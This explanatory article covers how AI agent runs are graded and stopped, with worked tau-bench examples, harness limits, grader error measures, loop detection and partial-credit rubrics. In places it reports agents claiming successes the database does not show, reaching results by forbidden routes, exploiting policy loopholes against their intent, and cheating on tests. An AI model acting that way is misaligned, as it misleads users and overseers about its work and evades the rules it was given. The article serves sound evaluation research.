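# Grading the outcomes of AI agent runs and detecting runs that loop or stall

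## What a run is and what has to be decided about it

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act. The model reads an instruction, picks an action such as a database query or a computer command, reads the result and picks again, until it stops or something stops it. A run is one such attempt at one task. Developers test agents on fixed sets of tasks, called benchmarks, to find out what a new model can do and to catch faults before customers encounter them. Companies that already use agents want to know which recent runs went wrong. Both have to reach a verdict from a long record of messages and actions. This is harder than marking an exam answer because a run may take dozens of steps, changes things as it goes, and often ends with the agent's own claim that it succeeded.

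### One run, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simulated shop for testing customer-service agents and prints several runs in full. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing the database, and a second language model plays the customer, following an instruction the agent can't see. In one task, the customer, Yusuf Rossi, has received an order of five items and wants to exchange the keyboard for one with clicky switches and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home. The policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent must have both items on the list before it submits the exchange.

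Rossi opens by asking about "a couple of exchanges". The agent, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, asks for his email address. He prefers not to give it and offers his name and postcode instead. The agent makes its first tool call, a lookup by name and postcode, and the database returns his customer number. Anything the environment returns after an action, such as this number, is called an observation. Two more calls fetch the order, whose status is "delivered", and the range of keyboards. The agent lists the options, Rossi picks one and confirms, and the agent submits the exchange as its eighth action. The order's status changes to "exchange requested". The agent reports success and a refund of $3.17.

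Rossi brings up the thermostat only after the first exchange. The agent finds a compatible one at $249.01, gets his confirmation and submits a second exchange, but the tool returns an error because only orders in the "delivered" state qualify. The agent then hands the case to a human colleague with a note saying that the order is "delivered", which is wrong because the first exchange had changed its status. The run ends after seven messages and seven tool calls.

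The *task* consists of the shop's starting state, Rossi's request and the criterion for success. The *run* is GPT-4o's one attempt at the task, and the *trajectory* is the full record of what the agent wrote and did and what the environment returned. The *harness* is the software that gives the model its tools, carries out its calls, enforces limits and keeps the record. The *end state* is what the database contains when the run ends, which here includes a keyboard exchange but no thermostat exchange. The *grader* turns the finished run into a score. Here it is an automatic check, a short program that compares the final database with the one correct outcome and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. A run that passes both tests scores 1, and any other run, including this one, scores 0.

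Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for run, "transcript" for trajectory and "outcome" for end state. It also divides the harness into the software that makes a model into an agent and the software that runs and grades the tests. A score always reflects the model and harness together, so a better score may come from a change to either. Anthropic lists three kinds of grader, which are automatic checks in fixed code, model judges (language models that grade) and people. Automatic checks are cheap and repeatable but brittle. People are slow and expensive, and developers use their grades to calibrate the model judges.

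One run is also only a sample of what an agent does. GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on the retail tasks, but Yao and colleagues estimated that it had less than a 25% chance of solving the same task in all of eight attempts.

### Three decisions

An evaluator has to decide whether the run is still making progress, whether it is over, and how good its result is. Rossi's run shows how each decision can go wrong.

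In τ-bench, a run ends when the simulated customer sends a stop marker, and the agent may take at most 30 actions. If the harness had instead ended the run at the agent's first report of success, it would have done so before Rossi mentioned the thermostat. An agent's claim to have finished is some evidence that the run is over, but much weaker evidence that the job is done. Waiting too long to end a run wastes tokens and time.

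The result is also debatable. This run scores 0, the same as a run in which the agent did nothing, although Rossi did get his keyboard exchange. Partial credit exists for such cases. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated Rossi approved the single exchange without knowing that he would get only one, but they hold the agent responsible for telling him. Some failures come from the task itself. Of 40 failed GPT-4o runs on the retail tasks, they traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction, which they then fixed.

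Progress is the hardest of the three to judge. If the agent had kept resending the refused exchange, it would have been in a loop, because the database follows fixed rules and would have returned the same error every time. Instead, the agent used the exchange tool twice and the product lookup twice, each time for a different item. A crude detector that counted repeated tool names would have wrongly raised an alarm. A detector can also miss a run that has already failed. After the eighth action nothing could save this run, because the shop has no tool for withdrawing an exchange request. The later actions still look productive, with a new request, fresh information and a confirmed choice. A monitor that looked for exact repeats would have found none, while one that checked the one-exchange rule could have stopped the run six actions early without changing its score.

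### Grading the end state or the trajectory

A flight-booking agent may end its run by saying that it has booked the flight. Anthropic defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where the agent reports a success that the database does not show, such as an airline agent announcing a $686 refund that was never recorded. A grader that checks only the end state cannot be misled by the agent's message.

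End-state grading also lets the agent choose its own approach. In Anthropic's experience, checks that require specific tool calls in a set order are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. For example, Rossi's agent could have looked up the thermostat before the keyboard and served him at least as well.

Grading only the end state ignores how the agent reached it. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could return a customer's goods without asking for confirmation, which the policy forbids, and still score 1. This is corrupt success, where the agent reaches the right end state by a forbidden route. It differs from false success, where the end state is wrong but the agent claims it is right. End-state grading can also miss cheating, so NIST, the US standards institute, advises evaluators to review transcripts for it. Only the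 trajectory contains evidence of how the agent reached the end state. But grading trajectories requires deciding which routes are acceptable, and people disagree about that.

They disagreed over a case that Anthropic reported with its model Claude Opus 4.5 on *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), the successor to τ-bench. In the airline domain, the policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, but it lets any passenger pay for a higher cabin, and tickets in higher cabins allow flight changes. The model combined these rules and worked out that it could upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight. The answer key called for a refusal, so the run failed.

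Anthropic's engineering post presents this as a better solution for the user that the test wrongly marked down. The model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests, describes it less favourably, as a path to an outcome that the policy "was designed to prevent" and a gap between the letter and the spirit of an instruction. The dispute is over which end state the task should have asked for, since nobody disputes what the agent did or what the database held afterwards. Under the written policy the agent has the better case, because the rules permit each step. An airline that meant to hold basic economy passengers to their flights would object to the result, and Anthropic found that the behaviour disappeared once the policy stated that intent.

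The system card lists a second loophole, in which the model cancelled the ticket and booked a new one. Here the benchmark's own history muddies the matter. Yao and colleagues had illustrated the original airline domain with a basic economy passenger to whom the agent should refuse a change and then propose exactly that, cancelling and rebooking. (The policy sets conditions on cancelling, so the two cases may differ.)

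Such choices affect scores. When Anthropic corrected the airline tasks and reran its models, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 70.1% to 87.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 70% to 77.4%, turning a near tie into a ten-point lead for Opus. The corrections also fixed faults other than the loopholes, and Anthropic's own models gained from them, though the company submitted the corrections to the benchmark's developers. Anthropic recommends against using the original airline section to compare models.

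τ-bench's database comparison gives the same answer every time, but a person chose the target state it checks for. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) says the comparison provides unambiguous success criteria that eliminate subjectivity, which is true only of the comparison itself.

### Measuring a grader's errors

International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government AI institutes, tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. (Agents fall outside the guide's formal scope, though it considers many of its practices applicable to them.) Studies that do this report their results in a handful of measures. Take 100 invented runs, each with a verdict from careful reviewers, which counts here as the truth, and a verdict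 from a grader:

| | Reviewers: success | Reviewers: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 54 | 8 |
| Grader: fail | 6 | 32 |

A *false positive* is a failed run that the grader passes. Here it passes 8 of the 40 failed runs, a false positive rate of 20%. A *false negative* is a successful run that the grader fails. It fails 6 of the 60 successful runs, a false negative rate of 10%. (For a detector that flags bad runs, the meaning is reversed, and a false positive is a good run that it flags.) The grader reports a success rate of 62%, close to the true 60%, even though 14 of its 100 verdicts are wrong. The errors nearly cancel only because of this mix of successful and failed runs. If only 10 of 100 runs had succeeded, a grader with the same error rates would pass 9 of those and 18 of the 90 failures. It would report a success rate of 27% instead of 10%, and two-thirds of the runs it passed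 would be failures.

False negatives can be just as damaging as false positives. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. The grader had rejected answers such as "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". According to Anthropic, the score rose to 95% after repairs to the grading and the tasks and a switch to a less restrictive harness. It is unknown how much each change contributed to the gain.

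*Kappa* measures agreement beyond chance. In the table, grader and reviewers agree on 86 runs of 100. Some of that would happen even if the grader handed out its 62 passes at random: both would say "success" on 0.62 × 0.60 of the runs and "failure" on 0.38 × 0.40, which makes 52.4% in all. Kappa is the agreement above that level as a share of the most there could be:

(0.86 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524) ≈ 0.71

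A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all runs end the same way. If reviewers judge that 90 of 100 runs succeeded, a grader that passes every run agrees with them 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

*AUC* applies to graders and detectors that give a score instead of a verdict. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. If a detector rates runs for their risk of failure, it might give two failed runs 0.8 and 0.4 and three successful runs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failed run scores higher in five of the six pairs of a failed and a successful run (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. On customer-service runs, Advani found that no model judge got above 0.65 at telling false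 successes from real ones, while a simple classifier built on word frequencies reached 0.83. AUC describes only the ranking, so somebody still has to choose the score at which to raise an alarm, and a high AUC does not guarantee few false alarms when failures are rare.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers audit automatic checks by re-examining graded runs for wrong verdicts. These audits can show how often a check errs on the tasks inspected, and why. Comparisons with human reviewers address the broader question of whether an expert would accept work that passes the check. Researchers test model judges by comparing a language model's verdicts with known outcomes, but a good result on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

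For stuck runs, studies of recorded trajectories count loops and stalls and show whether they correlate with failure. They cannot show that a loop caused the failure, since a task the agent can't do may produce both. Experiments in breaking loops can come closer to showing cause, because they compare success with and without a change to the agent or the harness. Replays apply a stopping rule to finished trajectories with known outcomes. They show how many steps the rule would have saved and how many successes it would have cut off, but not what an agent would have done if it had been warned instead of stopped.

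## How evaluators decide that a run has ended

A language model can always produce another message, so a run ends only when some rule ends it. The agent may submit an answer, a simulated user may close the conversation, or the harness may reach a hard limit. A run can also end because the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) is full, the harness can't read the agent's output, a machine or connection fails, or a monitor stops it. AgentBench, an early suite of agent tests from 2023, labelled each run by how it ended: completed, context limit exceeded, invalid format, invalid action or turn limit reached.

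The reason a run ends affects what an evaluator can learn from an unsuccessful run. An agent that submits a wrong answer has failed, but one that runs out of time might have succeeded with ten more minutes, and a crash may have nothing to do with the agent. Harness documentation and source code contain the rules for handling these cases, but not how often each one occurs. Most of the examples here come from Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and WebArena, a 2023 benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on replicas of websites, such as a shop and a discussion forum.

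### Submission by the agent

Inspect's standard agent calls tools in a loop until it calls a tool named "submit". Some other harnesses end the run as soon as the model sends a message without a tool call. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* explains that this can end a run too early, because models sometimes announce a tool call and then fail to make it. With a submit tool, the harness can prompt the agent to continue instead.

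A submission does not always end the run. Inspect allows one attempt by default, but a developer can permit more. The harness then grades each submission and lets the agent continue if the submission is wrong. UK AISI compares this to an engineer who tries several fixes for a bug and runs the tests after each. Allowing multiple attempts suits tasks where the agent would get such feedback in real life. On other tasks it makes the test easier, because the agent learns something from every rejection.

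The cybersecurity tests in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* did not limit the number of submissions. The agent had to find a hidden string, called a flag, and an attempt ended when it submitted the correct flag, overran the context window or used 2.5 million tokens. A wrong answer never ended a run, so every failed run was one that reached the context or token limit. An evaluator who excluded those runs would report a success rate of 100%.

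WebArena's agents end a run with a stop action, which includes the answer if the task asks for one. *NNetNav* (2024) reproduces an example prompt in which the last action is "stop [$279.49]". In τ-bench the simulated customer ends the run, so the agent doesn't have to guess whether the customer wants anything else. But a mistake by the model playing the customer can then fail the run, as it would have if the simulated customer, Rossi, had ended the conversation before mentioning the thermostat.

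### Hard limits

An agent may get stuck on a task it cannot realistically complete, and a single command may hang indefinitely. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* therefore recommends some combination of caps. Inspect can cap messages, turns, tokens, clock time, working time and cost. These caps constrain agents in different ways, so the choice of cap can matter as much as its size.

A turn limit counts only calls to the model, while a message limit also counts user messages and tool results. If a conversation opens with two messages and each turn adds a tool call and its result, a limit of 30 messages allows 14 turns. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* notes that some models describe a plan in one turn and make the tool call in the next. These models would take about half as many actions before reaching a turn limit.

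Token limits tighten as a run goes on. Inspect by default counts the text that the model reads as well as the text it writes, and each call sends the conversation so far. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the first call uses about 1,000, the second 2,000 and the *n*th 1,000*n*. After *N* calls the total is

1,000 × *N*(*N* + 1) / 2

which reaches 496,000 at the 31st call. A budget of 500,000 tokens therefore runs out after 31 steps. If the evaluator counted only what the model writes, at 300 tokens a step, the same budget would last for more than 1,600 steps. Inspect supports both methods, and also a weighted mix that might count input at a tenth of its size. "A budget of 500,000 tokens" says little unless the evaluator also states which tokens count.

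Under a clock-time limit, an agent can lose minutes while the harness waits for an overloaded model provider. Inspect's working-time limit excludes these waits, but it can also exclude some real work, such as programs running in the background, so UK AISI advises setting a clock limit as well. A separate time limit on each command stops one hung command from using up all of the run's time.

When one agent calls another and the second reaches its own limit, Inspect may end the whole run or return a message to the first agent, which carries on. This depends on how the developer connected the two agents. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records a fix for one kind of connection, after which an agent's limit ends only that agent instead of the whole run. The same agent could therefore score differently on the same task under two versions of Inspect.

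To check that a limit is generous enough, UK AISI suggests having a capable model attempt the task and recording how many turns, tokens and seconds it takes. This catches limits that no model could meet, but a slower or more verbose model may still need more room. Comparing two models under the same cap therefore partly measures their efficiency. That may be useful to a customer who pays by the token, but someone testing whether a model can do a dangerous task at all would want the cap high enough that few runs reach it.

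Machine resources also limit runs, often unintentionally. Anthropic warns that a memory shortage can make several runs fail for the same reason. These failures aren't independent, so repeating the test under the same conditions doesn't average them out. Running many tests in parallel can cause such a shortage, and the score then depends partly on how many runs the evaluator started at once.

Measuring the effect of any of these limits requires changing only that limit. Claude Opus 4.5's gain on CORE-Bench can't be used for this because other things changed along with the harness.

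### Full context windows, unreadable output and repetition

When the conversation fills the model's context window, Inspect's standard agent stops by default and logs the reason. A developer can instead have the harness compress the conversation, or shorten it by roughly 30% by deleting older messages. If compression is turned on, it starts at 90% of the window by default, according to UK AISI. If the harness keeps deleting old messages, the message count may never reach the run's message limit, so UK AISI suggests a time or token limit for such runs.

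WebArena's harness stops a run after 30 steps by default. It also stops after three consecutive outputs that it can't turn into an action, which can happen even when the agent's plan is sensible. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) describes one such output, in which the model reasoned that it should scroll down the page but wrote the action in the wrong format, so the harness did nothing.

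The harness also has a simple monitor for repetition. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* describes the rule as more than three repeats of the same action on the same observation. The benchmark's code is stricter because it stops the run at the third equivalent action in a row, without comparing observations. It therefore stops an agent that scrolls three times down a long page of reviews, even though each scroll reveals new text. For typing, the code counts equivalent actions anywhere in the run, so it can stop an agent that returns to the same search at three different points. A reader who knew only the paper's description would mistake some of these stops for loops.

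Developers can add their own monitors to Inspect by supplying a function that decides after each step whether the agent should continue. The function might count errors or use another model to judge the run. Inspect doesn't count its built-in monitors' model calls against the agent's budget, so these monitors don't use up the agent's turns.

### Crashes and hung runs

A crash may come from the model provider, the virtual machine, the grader or the agent's own code. By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first crash, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*. Evaluators can instead tolerate a set number or share of crashes, and Inspect then leaves the crashed runs unscored. They can also have Inspect rerun the crashed runs, or grade whatever state those runs left behind.

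If an operator kills an evaluation because a few runs are hanging, Inspect will normally restart those runs on the next attempt, and they may hang again. UK AISI notes that this cycle can go on forever. The operator can break it by closing the unfinished runs as "operator terminations". Another setting limits how many runs the operator can close this way, so that nobody mistakes a provider outage affecting most of the evaluation for a few stuck agents.

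### Scoring a run without a submission

Take 100 invented runs. In 50 the agent submits and passes, and in 30 it submits and fails. Another 12 hit a limit, of which 4 leave the environment in a state that would pass. The last 8 crash. The success rate depends on what the evaluator does with the 20 runs that never reached a submission:

| Rule | Successes | Runs counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
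| Fail every run without a submission | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Grade the state left at a limit, fail crashes | 50 + 4 = 54 | 100 | 54% |
| Grade the state left at a limit, exclude crashes | 50 + 4 = 54 | 100 − 8 = 92 | 58.7% |
| Exclude every run without a submission | 50 | 100 − 20 = 80 | 62.5% |

The agent did the same work in all four rows. A developer who used the last rule could report a score 12.5 points higher than a competitor who used the first.

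Inspect can produce several of these figures, depending on its settings. It grades runs that hit a limit on whatever they left, although UK AISI expects nearly all of them to be incorrect. If the evaluator allows up to 10% of runs to crash, the eight crashes are tolerated and the reported rate is 58.7%. If the evaluator has Inspect grade crashed runs too, and none of them left a passing state, the rate is 54%. By default, the first crash would have stopped the evaluation, so there would be no final figure.

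In WebArena, the effect of hitting a limit depends on the task. When the harness cuts a run short, it inserts a stop action whose answer is a notice such as "Early stop: Reach max steps 30", then grades the run as usual. If the task was to change something on a website, the grader may find the change in place and pass the run. If the task was to answer a question, the notice replaces the answer and the run fails, even if the agent had already found the right answer. When a run crashes with an unhandled error, the code logs the error, records no score and averages over the remaining runs.

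The four runs that left a passing state could reasonably be graded as passes or failures. A user who opened the repaired program or the corrected order would find the job done. But the agent hadn't identified the job as finished, and with more steps it might have undone its own work. Grading the state tests whether the agent can produce the result. Requiring a submission also tests whether it can identify when to stop, which matters more if nobody will be checking on it.

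Excluding runs that hit a limit is much harder to defend. Difficult tasks tend to take longer, so the exclusion removes mostly failures, 8 out of 12 in this example. Excluding them also rewards an agent for never submitting when it is unsure. Even if all eight crashed runs had passed, the pass rate across all 100 runs would have been 62%, still below the 62.5% in the last row.

Crashes are harder to judge because some of them are accidents. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* separates failures by whose output was faulty. If the agent's answer doesn't follow the required format, Inspect's standard text-matching graders mark it incorrect and the run stays in the total. If a model judge returns a verdict that the software can't read, the run is excluded because the measurement failed. This division is sensible, but an error message doesn't always show what caused the failure. If a virtual machine runs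 out of memory and crashes, it may have been too small for the task, or the agent may have started a program that needed more memory than any reasonable machine would have. Inspect's documentation for contributors, UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, asks developers to run their test on a frontier model and read the logs for provider errors and tool faults that could lower the score.

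Excluded runs can also be missing from the summary of results. If an evaluator runs one task twice, and Inspect scores the first run as correct but gets no verdict on the second, by default it gives the task a score of 1.0. The summary then counts zero unscored tasks, although the missing verdict is still visible in the log for the second run.

Rerunning crashed runs avoids gaps in the data but, as UK AISI warns, can introduce bias. If a bug in the agent causes crashes only on certain inputs, the agent gets extra attempts on exactly those inputs. Suppose an agent passes a task in 40% of attempts, fails in 20% and crashes in 40%. Allowing one rerun after a crash raises its chance of passing to 40% + (40% × 40%) = 56%. An agent that submitted a wrong answer instead of crashing would get no rerun. UK AISI recommends checking afterwards whether results on the rerun tasks differ noticeably from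 the rest.

### Agents that stop too early or never submit

An agent can also end a run before the work is done. Sometimes this happens by mistake, as when the model describes its next tool call without making it. When a message contains no tool call, Inspect prompts the model to continue, or to submit if it has finished. If the developer has turned off the submit tool, such a message ends the run by default, and an agent that only described its next tool call is graded on unfinished work.

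A reminder of this kind can't catch an agent that submits too soon, because a premature submission looks like a proper one. Some harnesses compare the agent's progress with its own plan. The source code of *agent loop*, a program on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a guard for when the agent stops calling tools while items on its plan remain open. The guard lists those items and instructs the agent to make at least one more tool call. It misses agents that have wrongly ticked off every item, and it makes unnecessary work for agents that have finished the job but forgotten to update the list. *NNetNav* uses a simpler rule for agents that explore websites to generate practice tasks, telling them to take between 4 and 40 actions. The minimum makes sense for exploration, where very short runs yield dull tasks, but many real tasks need fewer than four actions.

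An agent can also complete the task and keep going. In the worked example, the four passing runs that reached the limit may have done this, with the agent rechecking a finished repair until its budget ran out. Reminding the agent that it can submit may help, but only if it has stopped calling tools.

Any harness that prompts an agent to continue also needs a rule for when to stop. If a model kept replying to Inspect's reminder without calling a tool, the conversation would eventually fill the context window and end the run. If the developer had set Inspect to delete old messages, only a hard limit would end the run.

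### Agents with no effective limit

Developers of ordinary applications often leave out such a backstop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool for finding these omissions through static analysis, which examines source code without running it. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop", a path through the code that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents with nothing guaranteed to stop it.

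IAL-Scan first translates a project into a common list of elements, such as model calls, tool calls, retries, message histories and limits. It covers eight popular agent frameworks, because these often create a loop through a setting or a connection between components, with no visible loop in the developer's own code. It then joins the elements into a graph and looks for cycles. It keeps a cycle if an agent can reach it, each pass can incur costs or lengthen the stored conversation, and no effective limit covers it. Finally, the language model GPT-5.5 filters out cycles that look harmless.

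An exit that depends on the model producing a particular output is not an effective limit, since the model may never produce it. A limit in the wrong place is also ineffective. For example, capping an inner agent at ten turns achieves little if an outer loop can keep calling that agent without end.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub. The graph search produced 340 candidates, and the language model cut these to 74. Two of the authors then reviewed each finding and confirmed 68, a precision of 91.9%. The confirmed cases were in 47 projects (0.7% of the total). The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was a retry without a cap. In one project, the program keeps asking a model for a plan until it gets one that it can read and accept.

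In another confirmed case, a fix for early stopping can cause a loop in an assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. Nothing limits the number of repeats, and the conversation grows each time.

The 68 cases are places in the code where a run could continue indefinitely. The reviewers confirmed them by reading code, so the count doesn't show how often users run into an endless run or whether some of these loops nearly always exit after one or two passes. The six false alarms all had a working limit that was hard to spot, such as a framework's default of three iterations or a counter outside the loop.

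The number of missed cases is less certain. To look for misses, Hou and colleagues had a coding agent and a plain language model search the same code, then reviewed 239 places that only these had flagged. They found seven genuine loops that IAL-Scan had missed. But they ran this comparison only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan's graph search had already found a candidate, so nearly 6,300 projects were not checked for misses. The language-model filter's results also vary. Two repeats of the analysis found 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases, and runs with other models in place of GPT-5.5 found between 41 and 54.

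This kind of analysis misses some problems. IAL-Scan reads only Python and has trouble with custom schedulers and with stopping rules that depend on outside systems or on the meaning of a text. Hou and colleagues also exclude runs that make no progress for reasons invisible in the code, so an agent with a firm limit of 300 turns passes the check even if it spends all 300 on the same failed search.

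## Scoring complete, partial and incomplete outcomes

τ-bench scored Rossi's half-finished run 0. Many newer benchmarks would give the agent something for the keyboard exchange, but they disagree about how much.

### One run under six rules

Suppose an agent has to forecast a company's sales for next month from its past orders. The grader tests five requirements, called checkpoints, one by one. Each has a weight that reflects its importance.

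| Checkpoint | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Download the right records | 1 | Pass |
| Remove cancelled orders | 1 | Fail |
| Convert all amounts to one currency | 1 | Pass |
| Write a report in the required layout | 2 | Pass |
| Give the correct forecast | 5 | Fail |

The agent left the cancelled orders in, and its forecast was twice the correct figure. In the formulas below, *w* is a checkpoint's weight, *c* is the credit the run earns on it (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and *W* is the sum of the weights, here 10.

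| Rule | Formula | This run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 1 if every checkpoint passes, otherwise 0 | two fail | 0 |
| Gated | Σ *wcg* / *W* | 1/10 | 0.1 |
| Halved | 0.5 × (Σ *wc* / *W*) + 0.5 × *F* | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0 | 0.2 |
| Weighted | Σ *wc* / *W* | 4/10 | 0.4 |
| Unweighted | checkpoints passed / all checkpoints | 3/5 | 0.6 |
| Weighted, with credit for a near miss | Σ *wc* / *W*, with *c* between 0 and 1 | (4 + 5 × 0.5)/10 | 0.65 |

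The simplest form of partial credit is an unweighted count of the checkpoints a run reaches. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) uses this rule for hacking exercises, with checkpoints such as finding a password or gaining access to a machine. The checkpoints come from published solutions, which works because each exercise has only one solution path.

The designer can give the forecast more weight than the download. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage someone's everyday affairs, reports the share of weight earned as a score from 0 to 100. Agents earn some of the weight by acting at the right moment and some by staying within a limit, such as a budget, throughout the run.

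The halved rule comes from Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, a benchmark of 175 office tasks in a simulated software firm. *F* is 1 if the run passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise, so an unfinished run gets only half of the points it has earned. A run with 9 points out of 10 scores 0.45, and earning the last point raises its score to 1. Xu and colleagues wanted to record progress while strongly rewarding completion. Their best agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% under this rule. The formula implies that the same runs earned 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3% of the points.

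Gates deal with steps that depend on each other. *HEPTABENCH* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agents on particle physics, lets the designer mark any checkpoint as a gate. In the formula, *g* is 1 if the run has passed every gate before the checkpoint being scored, and 0 if it has failed one. In this example, the gate is removing cancelled orders, so only the download still counts. This is harsh, because the agent converted the currencies correctly. *HEPTABENCH*'s own two sets of tests use a gate only to require valid answer files, and let the scientific results earn credit independently.

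*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) uses a grader that can credit earlier checkpoints that seem to be missing if the task's final product is right. An agent that produces a correct spreadsheet must have read the inputs, even if its trajectory lacks the keyword the grader checks for.

The last row of the table gives credit for being close. Menzo and colleagues measure the distance between a submitted value *X* and the reference value on a logarithmic scale:

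*D* = |log₁₀(*X* / *X*ref)|, and credit = 10^(−*D*)

A forecast that is double or half the correct figure has *D* = 0.301 and earns a credit of 0.5. A forecast that is off by a factor of ten earns 0.1. When the agent has to submit many values, *D* is the median over all of them, so a few bad values don't ruin the score. But in a physics task with 48 graded values, an agent that got 25 exactly right would earn full credit on that checkpoint however wrong the other 23 were.

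For a second set of physics tasks, Menzo and colleagues award credit in steps instead of on a smooth curve. In one task, a value within about a factor of three of the reference earns 0.04, a value within 10% earns another 0.06, and a value within 1% earns another 0.08. A correct formula earns another 0.14.

### Writing the rubric

The list of checkpoints and weights is called a rubric, and writing one by hand takes a lot of work. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours on TheAgentCompany, or roughly 17 hours per task, though this includes preparing the data and programming the graders. For each task, they had to show that a successful run would get the full score. Someone who hadn't worked on the task then checked whether each checkpoint's points matched its importance.

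*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) has 108 long tasks on a desktop computer, with about 27 checkpoints each. A coding agent drafts tests from the rubric, two people complete the task independently, and several AI agents then attempt it to expose gaps. The developers look for ways to earn credit without doing the job. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the grader checks only the places along the way, a driving route would pass. They also look for correct answers that the grader would reject over harmless formatting differences. Fixed code does most of the grading. A model judge grades questions such as whether an email suits its context, which make up 11.5% of the total score.

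Two benchmarks for web agents also break long tasks into smaller requirements. Mind2Web 2 has 130 research-style searches, and judge agents check whether the answers are correct and properly attributed, according to HackerNoon's *Can Your AI Actually Use a Computer?*. Each of its rubrics is a tree, while Odysseys adds graded checkpoints to long web tasks. It isn't clear how much of this grading material people write by hand. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) cites Odysseys as an example of rubrics written by people, but its comparison table classes both benchmarks as automatically built.

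Qin and colleagues automate most of the process. People write general rules once, such as that each item must hold for any valid solution. A language model then applies the rules to a task's instruction and the benchmark's own test program, without seeing any runs. Each item must include a word-for-word quotation from the instruction, and a short program rejects items whose quotation doesn't appear there. For 87 tasks this produced 713 items, 82% of which the benchmark's existing tests already covered. The quotation proves that an item comes from the task, but the list may still be incomplete.

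A different model then reads the trajectory and marks each item "yes", "no" or "abstain". It may rely only on tool outputs and file contents, not on the agent's own claims. The score leaves out the abstentions:

score = "yes" items / ("yes" items + "no" items)

This avoids treating missing evidence as failure, but it can inflate the score of a run that left little evidence. A run with one "yes" and seven abstentions would score 1. Qin and colleagues therefore also report the share of items that the judge could decide. In another version of the score, they add the benchmark's official verdict as one more item, so a run that satisfies all nine items on its list but fails the official test scores 9/10.

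The method performs poorly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. The judge abstained on 42% of items there, and in 58 of 74 pairs made up of one successful run and one failed run, both runs got the same score. In one pair, both agents appeared to have met all three requirements from the bug report, and only the official tests showed that one repair didn't work.

Qin and colleagues asked five people to assess 96 runs from 12 tasks, then compared the scores with their opinions. When the reviewers preferred one run to another on the same task, the checklist agreed with them 73% of the time. A model judge that gave each run a single overall mark agreed 61% of the time, and TICK, an earlier method that generates yes-or-no questions for each task, agreed 69% of the time. The checklist clearly did better than the single mark but only slightly better than TICK's simpler questions,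 and 12 tasks are too few to show whether that small difference is real. Qin and colleagues report a similar result from Odysseys, whose rubric also agreed with people more closely than an overall judgement did.

The reviewers were an uncertain standard. Their ratings of overall progress agreed only moderately. They also gave failed runs an average of 7.9 out of 10, against 8.9 for successful ones, because they saw only the log and not the finished files. They agreed on all the individual requirements that two reviewers rated, but there were only 12 of these.

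The checklist's advantage over a single overall mark is less certain when both are compared with official results. The checklist had an AUC of 0.689 at separating passes from failures, compared with 0.619 for the overall mark. Qin and colleagues conclude that the checklist is more reliable, but they estimate the difference on identical runs at 0.056, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.118, so it could be zero.

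### Two scores for the same benchmark

OSWorld 2.0 shows how far full-completion and partial scores can diverge. Its tasks take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report while new emails arrive. The full-completion score is the percentage of tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines the partial score as the average score over all 108 tasks.

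Steel.dev, which compiles published results, listed these among others in late November 2026:

| System | Who ran the test | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | its developer | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Simular Sai | its developer | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | its developer | 72.6% | not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | a co-author of the benchmark | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | its developer | 66.9% | 32.0% |
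| GPT-5.6 Sol | a co-author of the benchmark | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | the benchmark's authors | 54.8% | 20.6% |

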